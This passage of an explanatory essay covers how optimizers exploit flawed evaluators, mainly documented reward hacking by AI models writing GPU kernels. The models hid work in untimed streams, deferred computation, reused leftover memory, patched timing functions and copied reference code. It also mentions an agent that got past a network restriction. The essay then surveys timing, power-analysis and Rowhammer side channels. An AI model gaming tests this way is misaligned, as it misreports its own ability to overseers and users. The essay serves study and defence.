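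Checking on a grid is a reasonable method for functions that change slowly. If the slope of f never exceeds L, and neighbouring points are a distance h apart, then every x is within h/2 of a checked point, so a function that passes cannot fall below −Lh/2. For a slope of at most 2 and a spacing of 0.01, that limit is −0.01, which may be close enough to zero. The example above has slopes of up to πnA, or about 3,100, so its limit is about −16 and the check guarantees almost nothing. The grid works well on the ordinary, smooth functions a mathematician might test it with, but a search may propose other kinds. Doubling the number of points catches this function but misses the one with twice the frequency, so checking every x requires a proof, for instance one in exact arithmetic.

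When a verifier wrongly accepts a solution, the result can be a false theorem. One of the 67 problems is to find how small the ratio can be between the peak of a non-negative function's convolution with itself (a kind of sliding overlap) and the square of the function's integral. Earlier work had placed the answer between 1.28 and 1.50992. Any function that meets the conditions proves an upper limit on the answer, so the search is for one with a low ratio. A function that dipped below zero between the checked points could give a lower ratio, but it would not prove an upper limit.

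Georgiev and colleagues could hardly have avoided approximations of this kind, because a computer cannot search through all functions. When a problem involved an infinite-dimensional space, they first reduced it to a finite one. The leak comes from treating a result about the reduced problem as a result about the original.

### Timing the work

When the score is speed, the evaluator needs a timer, and the timer may not cover all the work. The best-documented cases involve kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI systems. In KernelBench, a widely used test, a language model is given a reference program written with the software library PyTorch and has to write a faster kernel that gives the same results. A kernel that gives wrong results scores nothing. The score of a correct kernel depends on its speed-up, which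 is the reference program's time divided by the kernel's time.

*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a language model on 250 of these tasks, with the speed-up as the reward. A GPU takes its work from queues called streams. The main program puts work into a stream and carries on without waiting for the result. KernelBench put time markers into the main stream before and after the candidate's work and took the difference as the running time.

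Some of the trained model's programs opened extra streams and put their calculations there. The calculations ran at their usual speed, but the main stream had almost nothing to do between the two markers, so the measured time was very short. After the second marker, the evaluator waited for the whole GPU to finish before it compared the answers, so by then the calculations were complete and the answers were right.

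In the initial training, 82 of the 250 generated programs (32.8%) exploited the timer in this way, and the overall speed-up appeared to be 18 times. If that figure is an average over all 250 programs, and the other 168 ran 3 times as fast as their references, the 82 must have appeared to run nearly 50 times as fast. After Li and colleagues repaired the evaluation, they reported an average speed-up of 3.12 times and a median of 1.42. Their model had therefore learned something useful about GPU programming, though much less than it first appeared to have learned.

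To reduce noise, Li and colleagues timed each candidate for 30 minutes, alternated it with the reference program in random order, and repeated any speed-up above 3 on a second GPU. More careful measurement of this kind would not have exposed the trick, because hidden work, like other leaks, survives repeated measurement. To include that work, the timer has to wait for all the streams.

The model's programs could also postpone the work instead of moving it. One program was supposed to multiply two matrices, but returned an object that only stored the two inputs and reported the correct shape for the answer. The multiplication happened after the timer had stopped, when the correctness check read the numbers. Users of the code on GitHub noticed this method before Li and colleagues did.

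Two other tricks interfered with the task itself. Some programs reduced the task's settings, such as the batch size (the number of examples to process together), and finished sooner because they had less to do. Others saved a result with the memory address of its input and returned that result when a later input had the same address. A new input normally needs a new answer, so this should have failed the correctness check. In a few cases, however, the old answer was within the permitted error of the new one.

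### Memory that already holds the answer

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (*Kevin*, 2025) found another fault in KernelBench while training the model Kevin to write GPU kernels. The evaluator ran the reference program immediately before the candidate. When the candidate then allocated memory for its output, it received the memory that had just held the reference program's output, with the correct answer still in it.

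A candidate could therefore calculate part of the answer, leave the rest of the memory alone and pass. Suppose the answer is a table of four million numbers and the candidate fills in only the first million. The evaluator compares all four million with the reference answer and finds no difference, because the memory for the other three million still holds the reference values.

Programmers have good reason not to set memory to zero first when a kernel will write every number in its output, since clearing takes time and gains nothing. One of Kevin's own correct programs requests uncleared memory for its output and then fills all of it. Under the rules of programming, uncleared memory may contain anything, so a correct program must not depend on its contents. On an actual machine, that memory holds definite values, just as a logic gate does something definite when its input lies in the forbidden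 zone, and in this case they were the only values that would pass the test.

The reward for leaving work out would have been large. Baronio and colleagues scored each correct kernel as

S = 0.3 + T_baseline / T_kernel

and gave incorrect ones zero. A complete kernel that is exactly as fast as the baseline scores 1.3. If it calculates only a quarter of the answer in a quarter of the time, it scores 4.3. A kernel that leaves out slightly more of the work is slightly faster, so selection could reach this leak in small steps, right up to a kernel that calculates nothing. Baronio and colleagues describe this as something the evaluator allowed and give no count of kernels that did it. They removed the fault by running the candidate before the reference program.

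Some of their models did cheat in simpler ways. A small model often copied the PyTorch reference program instead of writing a kernel, or wrote a faulty kernel that fell back on the reference when it failed. A copy gives correct answers at the normal speed, which scores 1.3. Better isolation would not change that score if the evaluator still checked only answers and speed, so the fault was in the objective.

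### How often it happens

The most detailed counts come from NVIDIA, which makes the GPUs in question. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, set language-model agents to work on 235 kernel problems taken from 124 AI models. Automatic checks and a second language model examined the submissions, and together they rejected 589 of about 4,060 (14.5%) for exploiting the evaluation. Four methods account for most of these:

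| Method | What the program does | Submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Precision downgrade | Calculates with less precise numbers, then converts the result to the required format | 259 |
| Monkey patching | Replaces functions that the evaluator uses for timing | 134 |
| Stream injection | Puts work into a stream that the timer does not cover | 100 |
| Reuse of cached output | Saves the answer during the correctness check and returns it during timing | 67 |

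Lin and colleagues sort the exploits into three families. Concurrency exploits hide work from the timer by running it in other streams or background threads. State caching relies on the evaluator running the same kernel many times. It includes the postponed calculation that Li and colleagues encountered, and kernels that stop calculating after passing the first check. The third family, environment manipulation, consists of monkey patching and precision downgrades.

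Monkey patching, in which a running program replaces an existing function with its own, is the clearest example of a shared substrate. Python allows this even for functions in other people's libraries, so a candidate that runs in the same process as the timer can substitute a function that reports a shorter time. The timer is an object in memory that the candidate can change, although the designer thinks of it as outside the experiment.

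Precision downgrades are harder to classify. The program calculates the answer less accurately but passes because the permitted error is too large. Better isolation would not prevent this, so it looks more like a bad objective than a leak. Lin and colleagues allow lower precision in some problems, provided the result meets a tight tolerance. Without precision downgrades, the count falls from 589 to 330, or about 8% of submissions.

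One submission combined a gap in the timing with leftover memory. NVIDIA's software can record a sequence of GPU operations and replay it later with little overhead. The submission ran its kernel during the recording, which left the correct answer in the output memory. But the kernel ran on a different stream from the one being recorded, so the recording was empty. The timed replays did nothing and took almost no time, while the correct answer remained in memory from the first run. Lin and colleagues call the method particularly sophisticated. A human programmer could produce the same result by forgetting to tell the kernel which stream to use, so it is impossible to tell from the code alone whether the loophole was exploited deliberately.

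NVIDIA's 14.5% counts only the submissions that the checks rejected, so it may miss some exploits and include some legitimate programs. It is not comparable with the 32.8% in CUDA-L1 because it is a share of all submissions, whereas Li and colleagues counted one program for each task after training had favoured high scores. Exploits are probably more common among the programs that a search keeps than among all those it tries.

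### When a language model writes the candidates

GenProg rearranged statements without any model of test programs, so it found a loophole only when a rearrangement happened to produce one. It could hardly have produced the postponed matrix multiplication, which needs a new type of object that stores the inputs, reports the right shape and does the arithmetic on request. That takes about a dozen lines of code that have to fit together. Most of those lines are useless without the others, so small rewarded steps would not lead to it.

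A language model can, in one attempt, write code that postpones a calculation until someone needs the result, because this is a standard programming technique and models have seen many examples of it. More generally, Georgiev and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve's changes to a program follow the program's logic and the user's advice rather than being random. They report that AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples from a language model, while its predecessor FunSearch used millions.

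In the earlier calculation, 1 candidate in 10,000 used the leak, so 100 trials had about a 1% chance of finding it. If a language model proposes the same leak once in 100 attempts, that chance rises to about 63%, even though the fault in the evaluator is unchanged. A short search is therefore weaker protection when the candidates come from a language model.

Training may also teach such a model how evaluators fail. KernelBench and discussions of its weaknesses are public, so later models' training data may include descriptions of the extra streams and the postponed calculations. This is likely, given how companies train language models, though neither Li and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues test it. Some of NVIDIA's agents submitted machine code disguised as text, which the program loaded when it ran. This hid the instructions from anyone reviewing the source code. It is consistent with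 a search that takes account of the reviewer, but an agent might also have had an ordinary reason to load compiled code.

Tricks that exploit a leak can spread from one program to another through the text that the model reads, much as they spread through Thompson's population through inherited bits. During training, Li and colleagues showed their model two earlier programs with their speed-ups and asked it to explain why one was faster. Because their selection rule favoured high-scoring programs, a program with a false speed-up that passed the checks was likely to become an example for later ones. Lin and colleagues similarly gave each new group of agents the accepted solutions of the previous group.

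Unlike GenProg, a language model can follow instructions. Li and colleagues instructed the model in its prompt not to save earlier results or change the task's settings. However, they concluded that instructions alone could not solve the timing problem and that the evaluator had to change.

Training can favour an exploit that first appears by chance, so the model need not intend to cheat. Baronio and colleagues generated 16 programs at a time for each task. They adjusted the model according to each program's normalized score, which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 15 programs fail and score zero while the 16th copies the reference and scores 1.3, the 16th has a normalized score of √15, or nearly 4. If 8 programs score 1.3 and the other 8 score zero, each of the successful programs has a normalized score of 1. An exploit is therefore reinforced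 almost four times as strongly when it is the only success as when it is one of eight. The size of the raw score doesn't affect these results because it cancels out.

This helps to explain why the small model cheated so often. It could rarely write a correct kernel, so training had few honest solutions to reward instead of the copies. Partly for this reason, Baronio and colleagues replaced it with a larger model, QwQ-32B. The larger model still took shortcuts when a task asked it to combine several operations, sometimes rewriting the easy ones and leaving the one that needed the most computation to PyTorch. A more capable model succeeds honestly more often, which weakens the pressure towards exploits, but it can also write exploits that a weaker model could not. Which effect is larger probably depends on how hard the task is compared with exploiting the loophole.

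When an agent can use a computer freely, the substrate includes everything the agent can reach, not just the test program. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got past a restriction on its network access.

Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR, a research organisation, measures AI systems by their time horizon, the length of task they complete half the time, where length is how long the task would take a skilled person. In June 2026 it reported that the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated. An evaluator that cannot detect cheating counts every undetected exploit as a success, even if nobody chose that scoring rule.

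## Timing, power analysis and Rowhammer

Cryptographers describe a cipher as a mathematical function, and programmers describe memory as a set of numbered locations that keep whatever a program puts in them. Real devices also take time, draw current and store bits as electric charge. Since the 1990s, security researchers have shown that attackers can use each of these physical properties to read or change data that looks safe in the abstraction. These attackers looked for leaks deliberately, unlike the optimizers described so far, which came across them while raising a score.

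### A password checked one byte at a time

Suppose a program compares an eight-byte password with the stored one, byte by byte, and stops at the first byte that differs. In the abstraction, the program returns only yes or no, so a wrong guess rules out just one of the 256⁸ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) possible passwords.

The abstraction omits the running time, which depends on how many leading bytes of the guess are right. The program makes one comparison if the first byte is wrong and at least two if it is right. An attacker can therefore try all 256 values of the first byte, keep the one that takes longest, and move on to the second. An eight-byte password takes at most 8 × 256 = 2,048 guesses. At a million guesses per second, that takes about two milliseconds, while trying every password would take over 500,000 years.

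As in the earlier example of a leak that needs 40 particular bits, the search is short because each correct part earns some credit. The password program gives this partial credit through its timing, though not through its answers.

One extra comparison takes perhaps a few nanoseconds, which is usually less than the variation in timing caused by other activity in the computer, so the attacker must time each guess many times and take the average. If a single timing varies by 100 times the difference of interest, 10,000 repetitions reduce the noise in the average to the size of that difference, and a reliable answer needs more. Even a million repetitions of each guess would require only about two billion measurements, far fewer than 10¹⁹.

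### Timing a private key

Paul Kocher, in *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (1996), applied this idea to public-key cryptography. In RSA, a system for encrypting and signing messages, and in Diffie-Hellman, a method for agreeing on a shared key, the owner of a secret number x calculates

R = yˣ mod n,

which is the remainder when yˣ is divided by n. An eavesdropper may know y and n. The security of both systems rests on the belief that finding x from the public numbers takes far too long, an argument that does not mention how long the owner's computer takes to find R.

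A simple program for this calculation reads the binary digits of x from left to right. For each digit, the program multiplies the running result by y if the digit is 1 and skips the multiplication if it is 0. It then squares the result, unless that was the last digit. For x = 13, or 1101 in binary, the running result is y, y², y³, y⁶, y¹² and finally y¹³.

The total time depends on the number of 1s in x, but this number reveals little about x. Kocher calculated that knowing the number of 1s in a 56-bit key for DES, an older cipher, provides an average of 3.95 bits of information, which leaves about 2⁵² keys to try.

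His attack recovers all of x, because the time for each multiplication also depends on the numbers involved. An attacker who knows y and the first few digits of x can repeat the owner's calculation up to that point. The attacker then knows which two numbers the owner's computer will multiply next if the next digit is 1, and can work out whether that multiplication would be slow. If the total time tends to be longer for messages where it would be slow, the computer is performing the multiplication and the digit is 1. Otherwise, the digit is 0.

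Kocher turned this into a test on variances. Let the total time be T = e + t₀ + t₁ + … + t_(w−1), where tᵢ is the time for digit i of a w-digit exponent, and e covers measurement error and overhead. The attacker guesses the first b digits, predicts their times for each message and subtracts the predictions from T. If the guesses are all right, the variance of what remains is

Var(e) + (w − b)·Var(t).

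If only the first c are right, the predictions after that point are unrelated to the real times, so subtracting them adds variance:

Var(e) + (w + b − 2c)·Var(t).

The printed paper has w − b + 2c in the second formula, evidently a mistake, since Kocher's next steps use the correct value. Each right guess thus lowers the variance by Var(t), and each wrong guess raises it by the same amount.

He tested this with RSAREF, a cryptographic toolkit, on a 120 MHz Pentium. One multiplication took 1,168 microseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 12 microseconds. A full calculation with a 256-bit exponent took about 0.42 seconds, with a standard deviation of 235 microseconds. RSAREF processes the exponent two bits at a time and averages 2.75 multiplications per pair, so correctly predicting one pair removes only about 0.7% of the variance in the total time.

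With 250 timings, which the computer could produce in under two minutes, the right guess left a smaller variance than a wrong one in 2,168 of 2,450 comparisons, or 88%. An attacker would make some mistakes over more than 100 pairs of bits, but could detect them. After a wrong guess, the attacker's simulated calculation no longer matches the real one, so later guesses stop reducing the variance and the attacker can go back. With four possibilities for each of 128 pairs, there are about 512 guesses to evaluate, plus any extra caused by mistakes, instead of 2²⁵⁶.

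Kocher points out that multiplying by y every time, and discarding the result when the digit is 0, does not fix the leak. The squaring that follows still works on different numbers depending on the digit, so its time varies too.

Kocher also described a more direct leak in a common shortcut for RSA. The shortcut starts by reducing y modulo a secret prime p, and if y is already smaller than p, there is nothing to subtract. RSAREF took an average of 42.1 microseconds when y was smaller than p and 73.9 when it was larger. An attacker who can choose y could use the timing to tell whether y is above or below p, and repeatedly halve the range that contains p. Kocher measured the time difference but described the attacks on this form of RSA as still theoretical.

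### Averaging the current

A smart card is a plastic card with a small processor that holds a secret key. Its designers think of it as taking in messages and returning results while the key stays inside. But transistors draw current when they switch, and the amount depends partly on the data. *Differential Power Analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and Jun, 1999) showed how to recover keys from these variations in current.

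They measured the current by putting a small resistor in the card's supply line and recording the voltage across it. They call the record of one operation a trace. A one-millisecond operation, sampled five million times a second, gives a trace of 5,000 points.

Some traces can be read by eye. A trace from a typical card shows all 16 rounds of a DES operation. A closer view shows where the processor jumped to another part of the program, so if the jump depends on a key bit, the trace reveals that bit. Kocher and colleagues note that string comparisons usually branch at a mismatch, as in the password example, and that the branch is clearly visible in the power trace and sometimes in the timing.

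Differential power analysis works even when the effect of a single bit is much smaller than the noise. It relies on the structure of DES, which uses 48 key bits in each round, in eight groups of six. The cipher combines each group with six bits of data and looks up the result in a table to get four output bits. Six key bits have only 64 possible values. For each value, an attacker who has recorded the encrypted messages can calculate what one particular bit inside the card would have been during each operation if that value were correct.

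The attacker then sorts the traces into two groups by whether the predicted bit is 1 or 0. At each point in time, the attacker averages the current in each group and subtracts one average from the other.

Suppose that at some moment, the card draws an extra current δ when the bit really is 1. With the right key guess, every trace in the first group has the extra current and none in the second does, so the difference between the averages is δ. With a wrong guess, the prediction is right only about half the time. About half the traces in each group then have the extra current, both averages rise by δ/2, and the difference is zero. More generally, if the predictions are right for a fraction p of the traces and the groups are equal in size, the difference is

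pδ − (1 − p)δ = (2p − 1)δ.

Kocher and colleagues mention that a wrong guess may be weakly related to the right one. If p is 0.55, for instance, a tenth of the signal remains.

Everything else that affects the current, including the other bits, heat and measurement error, averages out. If these influences have standard deviation σ, the difference between the averages of two groups of N/2 traces has a standard deviation of 2σ/√N. In one of their measurements, the effect of a single bit was about 40 microamps, several times smaller than the standard deviation at that point. If σ is 160 microamps, the figures are:

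| Traces | Signal, right guess (µA) | Signal, unrelated wrong guess (µA) | Remaining noise (µA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 0 | 32 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 40 | 0 | 3.2 |

With 100 traces, the signal is not visible. With 10,000, it is more than 12 times the noise. This fits the published measurement, in which the spike was more than ten times as large as the parts of the trace unrelated to the bit.

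With 1,000 traces, the signal is four times the noise, but that may not be enough, because the attacker looks for the largest spike among 64 guesses and perhaps 5,000 points in time, or 320,000 values. If these were independent, the largest would be about 4.6 standard deviations from zero by chance alone, or around 46 microamps, which is bigger than the real signal. This is the optimizer's curse again, and the attacker can escape it by collecting more traces. The attacker can also check a guess against the other three output bits of the same table. With another card, Kocher and colleagues could see the signal clearly after 1,000 traces.

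The attacker can reuse the same traces for all eight groups of key bits, so 8 × 64 = 512 guesses are enough to find 48 bits. DES keys have 56 bits, and the attacker can find the other eight by trying all 256 possibilities. As with the password, the leak lets the attacker solve a large problem in small independent parts. Without it, the attacker would have 2⁵⁶ (about 7 × 10¹⁶) keys to try.

The attacker needs to know the cipher but little about how the card carries it out, because the spike shows when the card handles the predicted bit. Kocher and colleagues had extracted keys from almost 50 products in their laboratory. They also report that an ordinary AM radio can pick up strong signals from many cryptographic devices, much as Layzell's evolved circuits apparently picked up signals from nearby PCs.

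They blame such weaknesses partly on the division of labour. Cipher designers, programmers and hardware engineers each make assumptions about the others' work, and often nobody checks whether those assumptions are consistent with each other. A mathematician can test a cipher thoroughly on paper without learning anything about the current a card draws.

### Memory rows that disturb their neighbours

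Timing and power attacks extract information from a system, while Rowhammer changes data inside it. Programmers expect reading memory to change nothing, and writing to one address to change only that address. In *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014) found that both expectations failed in most of the memory modules they tested.

The main memory of most computers is DRAM, which stores each bit in a cell as the presence or absence of charge on a tiny capacitor. The cells are arranged in rows, and each row has its own control wire, called a wordline. To read or write data in a row, the chip must first open the row by raising the voltage on its wordline. This connects the capacitors to sensing circuits, which read the charges and immediately restore them. The chip later closes the row by lowering the voltage.

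Charge leaks from a row's cells even when the row is not in use. The memory controller, usually part of the processor, therefore refreshes every row at fixed intervals (64 milliseconds for the DDR3 memory that Kim and colleagues tested). To refresh a row, the chip opens it, reads each cell and restores the value to full strength. Digital gates remove small errors in the same way. Refreshing works as long as each cell keeps enough charge to be read correctly at the next refresh.

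When a program repeatedly opens and closes one row in the chip, the changing voltage on the wordline makes some cells in nearby rows leak charge faster. If one of these cells loses too much charge before its refresh, its bit flips. The next refresh then makes the error permanent, because the chip reads the wrong value and restores it to full strength. The problem got worse as manufacturers made cells smaller and packed them closer together. Smaller cells hold less charge, which reduces their noise margin, and shorter distances strengthen the coupling between them.

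Kim and colleagues tested 129 DRAM modules containing 972 chips from three large manufacturers. They produced errors in 110 of the modules, including every one made in 2012 or 2013. The most sensitive module needed only 139,000 openings of one row within a refresh interval, about an eighth of the 1.14 million possible in that time. In the worst case, 1 cell in 1,700 was susceptible.

They also wrote a program that needed no special privileges and only read from memory. It flipped bits on all four processors they tried, causing between 59 and about 22,900 errors in the same 2-gigabyte module. A very similar control program also read memory repeatedly but caused no errors, because it stayed within a single row, which the controller could leave open. A programmer has no reason to care about this difference, because rows aren't part of the rules of memory.

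The errors matter for security because different programs often keep their data in neighbouring rows. The operating system stops a program from addressing another program's memory, but it does not control the leakage of charge. Kim and colleagues predicted that somebody could turn the errors into an attack, and Seaborn and Dullien (2015) did so with two working exploits. One altered the tables that record which memory a program may use, and the other escaped from a sandbox (a restricted environment for untrusted code). In their retrospective, *RowHammer*, Mutlu and Kim call the problem perhaps the first example of a circuit-level failure that became a practical and widespread security weakness.

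Memory manufacturers knew about disturbance errors long before 2014. Kim and colleagues write that the industry had known about them since the Intel 1103, the first commercial DRAM chip, and that manufacturers had isolated the cells and screened finished chips to guard against them. Intel had filed several patent applications about "row hammer" by 2012. So manufacturers included the effect in their models, but they expected their precautions to keep it from affecting programmers, whose model left it out.

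Kim and colleagues could only offer hypotheses, such as electromagnetic coupling or unintended conducting bridges, for how a wordline affects nearby cells. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (Mutlu, 2026) reports that existing accounts of the physical mechanisms do not fully explain the main observations, though new device simulations come closer by matching the errors measured on real chips. Attackers did not need an explanation because they only had to find out which bits flip, just as Thompson's search could use an effect that nobody has identified.

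### Rowhammer in 2025 and 2026

Error-correcting memory is only a partial remedy for Rowhammer. It stores extra bits with each 64-bit word, and the usual kind corrects one wrong bit and detects two, but three or more can go undetected. In one of their worst modules, Kim and colleagues found about 9.7 million words with one error, 181,856 with two, 2,248 with three and 18 with four. Error correction would have repaired the words with one error but might have missed the damage in the more than 2,000 words with three or four.

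Kim and colleagues proposed a different defence, called PARA. Each time the chip opens or closes a row, it refreshes the neighbouring rows with a small probability. If that probability is 1 in 1,000, the chance that a neighbour goes without a refresh through 139,000 openings is 0.999¹³⁹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10⁶⁰. The protection is much weaker if cells fail after fewer openings. At 1,024 openings, the chance is 36%, so the chip would have to refresh neighbouring rows far more often, leaving less time for useful work.

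Manufacturers mostly adopted target row refresh (TRR), in which the chip tries to identify the rows that programs open most often and refreshes their neighbours. It cannot track everything, and an attacker can look for access patterns that it misses. In *Phoenix*, Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026) worked out how TRR operates in DDR5, the current generation of computer memory. They found considerably fewer blind spots than in the previous generation, spread over many refresh intervals, but their attack could still exploit them. According to SecurityWeek's *Rowhammer Attack Demonstrated Against DDR5*, the attack worked on 15 devices from SK Hynix, the largest DRAM manufacturer, and could take full control of a computer in under two minutes.

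Researchers at ETH Zurich and Google disclosed Phoenix in September 2025. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* describes it as the first Rowhammer attack to gain higher privileges on a standard desktop computer with DDR5 memory. The ETH group told The Hacker News (*RowHammer Attack*, 2025) that the error correction built into DDR5 chips "does not stop RowHammer". Both reports concern SK Hynix memory, so they do not show how well other manufacturers' chips resist the attack.

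Rowhammer also affects graphics processors. Researchers at the University of Toronto showed in July 2025 that they could flip bits in the GDDR6 memory of Nvidia cards and make AI models less accurate. Nvidia advised users to turn on error correction, which reduces performance by roughly 10%, according to Daniel Sims in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*.

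*GDDRHammer et GeForge* (2026), a French news report, describes two stronger attacks that separate teams disclosed on 2 April 2026. The GDDRHammer team examined 25 graphics processors and produced on average 64 times as many bit flips as earlier work. The GeForge team produced 1,171 flips on one card model and 202 on another. Both attacks corrupted the tables the graphics processor uses to locate its memory and, through them, reached the computer's main memory, so an ordinary program running on the graphics card could take over the whole machine.

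Amir (2026), in *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*, presents GPUThor, an attack that appeared in September 2026, as evidence against Nvidia's reliance on error correction. The following month, Antipov (2026), in *Безопасность за чужой счёт. AMD замедлила DDR5 ради защиты от гипотетической атаки*, reported that AMD had slowed DDR5 memory as a precaution against Rowhammer. He added that there had been no real incidents so far, although ordinary users had already felt the effects of the protection. Daniel Sims also found no reports of Rowhammer outside research. The demonstrations show what is possible on particular hardware, but they are little evidence of how often criminals or spies use Rowhammer.

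### LeakyHammer

The latest memory standards include a more exact defence called per-row activation counting (PRAC). The chip counts how often each row has been opened. When a count reaches a threshold, the chip signals the memory controller to pause normal traffic, then refreshes the rows most at risk. If the threshold is low enough, no row can disturb its neighbours enough to flip a bit.

Bostancı, Canpolat and colleagues pointed out in *Understanding and Mitigating Covert and Side Channel Vulnerabilities Introduced by RowHammer Defenses* (2025) that these pauses create a timing channel. Whether a pause occurs depends on how programs have been using memory, and any other program using the same group of chips has to wait. A program can therefore learn something about another program's activity by timing its own memory requests. They call these attacks LeakyHammer.

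In their tests, a request that coincided with a pause took about 1.9 microseconds, nearly twice as long as one that coincided with an ordinary refresh. They used this difference to pass messages between two programs that had no permitted way to communicate. In each 25-microsecond window, the sender either used memory heavily enough to trigger a pause, which signalled a 1, or did nothing, which signalled a 0. This carried 38,600 bits per second, enough to transmit a 256-bit key in less than seven milliseconds. A similar channel through an older defence carried 48,600 bits per second.

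Those channels need a cooperating sender, such as malicious software that has access to a secret but no network connection. Bostancı and colleagues also tested a side channel, where the victim does not cooperate. They recorded a browser's memory activity as it loaded 11 popular websites, 50 times each, and let a second program observe the resulting pauses. A standard machine-learning classifier identified the website with up to 80% accuracy, compared with 9% for random guessing.

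All of this was simulated, because PRAC is an optional part of the DDR5 standard. The website test also assumed memory that fails after only 64 openings, far fewer than the chips of 2014 needed. Real machines may be noisier, but the message channels still worked under a good deal of simulated interference. The argument also does not depend on details of the simulator, because if a defence reacts to what one program does and the reaction delays other programs, those programs can detect it.

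Shortening the pause does not solve the problem, because Bostancı and colleagues could still detect any delay longer than about 10 nanoseconds, and even the shortest protective refresh takes 192. The leak disappears if the chip performs protective refreshes at fixed times, whatever the programs do, but the schedule must then always allow for the worst possible behaviour. In their simulations, this slowed programs by an average of 7% for memory that fails after 1,024 openings, and by 94.5% for memory that fails after 64. Starting the counters at random values slowed programs less at the lowest threshold (46.6%), but removed only 86% of the channel's capacity.

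Some defences do not have this leak. PARA refreshes rows at random, so an attacker cannot reliably trigger or recognise its actions. TRR hides its extra work inside refreshes that would happen anyway, but this limits how many rows it can protect. Bostancı and colleagues write that such defences are safe only for memory that can withstand several thousand openings. Phoenix also defeated the TRR in the DDR5 chips it targeted. A designer who wants fast memory, no flipped bits and no timing signal may therefore have to give up one of the three as cells get smaller.

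### Faster processors, more leaks

Processor designers have faced a similar conflict for longer. A processor's instruction set is an abstraction that specifies the result of each instruction but usually not how long it takes, so designers can add shortcuts that speed up common cases. But if a shortcut works only for certain data, a program's running time reveals something about its data.

Programmers who write cryptographic software know about the most common processor shortcuts. They use constant-time code, which keeps secrets away from operations whose timing depends on their inputs, so they need to know which operations those are. *Opening Pandora's Box* (Sanchez Vicarte, Shome and colleagues, 2021) examines what would happen to this knowledge if manufacturers built the shortcuts that researchers had already proposed. It analyses seven kinds of optimization from the published literature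 on processor design.

The paper compares the seven optimizations against a typical server processor, whose timing can reveal which memory addresses a program uses, which branches it takes, and the inputs to slow operations such as division. It treats integer addition and multiplication as safe on this processor, along with the values a program reads from or writes to memory. Each optimization makes some of these unsafe. With all seven together, "no instruction operand/result (or data at rest) is safe".

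One of the seven is the silent store. When a program writes a value that is already in memory at that address, the processor can save time by skipping the write. The memory contents are the same either way, but skipping the write can change the running time, from which an observer can learn whether the new value was equal to the old one. If an attacker can influence one of the two values, they can use each run to test a guess about the other. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues built silent stores into a processor simulator, found a way to amplify the small timing difference, and used it to break constant-time cryptography.

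The most serious example is a kind of prefetcher, a part of the processor that fetches data before the program requests it. Simple prefetchers follow patterns in the addresses a program uses, but this kind also reads the contents of memory. If a program repeatedly takes a number from one list and uses it as a position in a second list, the prefetcher can read the next few numbers early and fetch the data at those positions.

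This causes trouble when an untrusted program runs in a sandbox whose software checks that it never reads outside its own lists. The prefetcher runs ahead of the program and is not subject to these checks. It can read past the end of a list, treat the value there as a position, and fetch private data from outside the sandbox. If the pattern has three levels, the prefetcher then uses the private value as a position too, so which data it brings into the processor's fast memory depends on the secret. The program can detect which data was fetched by timing its own reads. By repeating the process, it could learn everything in the memory that the sandbox was supposed to protect, without making a forbidden read itself.

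Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues compare this with Spectre, a family of attacks made public in 2018. Spectre exploits instructions that a processor starts early on a guess and later cancels. Defences against Spectre focus on these guesses, so they would not stop a prefetcher that reads memory without cancelled instructions.

The study was mostly a warning about designs that manufacturers might adopt. In 2021 there was outside evidence that some Intel processors already had a limited form of silent stores, and Intel had recently patented the prefetcher. Researchers had demonstrated attacks on two other optimizations that were in use in limited forms. For the rest, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues relied on published proposals, patents and renewed interest among designers. They expected the pressure to adopt such designs to grow because manufacturers can no longer count on smaller transistors to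 make processors faster and need more elaborate shortcuts.

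## Where the security parallel holds and where it fails

A processor with silent stores can leak a secret without breaking its specification. A proof can miss such a leak because its guarantee covers only what its model includes. Security theorists illustrate this with a small example that involves neither timing nor electricity.

### A correct program that reveals the secret

Engineers often start from a specification that leaves some choices open, then write a program that settles them. The program refines the specification if the specification allows everything the program can do. Engineers can then prove a property once, for a short specification, and rely on it in every program that refines that specification.

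This fails for secrets. Let h be a secret bit, and suppose a specification says only that a program must set its output l to 0 or 1. Either output is possible whatever h is, so someone who sees l learns nothing about h. *Verifying Probabilistic Correctness in Isabelle with pGCL* (2012) gives this refinement:

l := h

The program always outputs 0 or 1, so it is correct, but it reveals the secret completely. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) explains that computer scientists call this the refinement paradox because refinement does not preserve an observer's ignorance. Morgan (2009) gives an even shorter example, in which a secret with two possible values is refined to one with only one possible value, so anyone who knows the program knows the secret.

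Noninterference, a property introduced by Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer, requires that nothing an observer can see depends on the secret inputs. Checking it means comparing runs that have different secrets, whereas checking refinement means looking at each run separately and asking whether the specification allows its output. Every run of l := h passes the refinement check, and the leak shows only when one compares the run with h = 0 to the run with h = 1.

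*A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) suggests that "paradox" may be an overstatement. Refinement is meant to preserve the properties a specification describes, and this specification describes the permitted outputs without mentioning secrecy. That is fair, but it means engineers have to state and prove secrecy separately. Kammüller (2024), in *Shadowing the Isabelle Insider and Infrastructure Framework*, looks for extra conditions that make refinement safe, using a flight-tracking system as an example.

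One remedy is to specify a fair coin toss instead of allowing either value. The program l := h then no longer qualifies, because it copies the secret instead of choosing at random. Another is to forbid open choices that an observer can see, as *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) does. According to the paper, engineers have verified several real systems under this restriction, including the operating-system kernel seL4. However, the paper's proofs do not cover timing. A program could toss the coin fairly, take a microsecond longer whenever h is 1, and still satisfy a specification that does not mention time.

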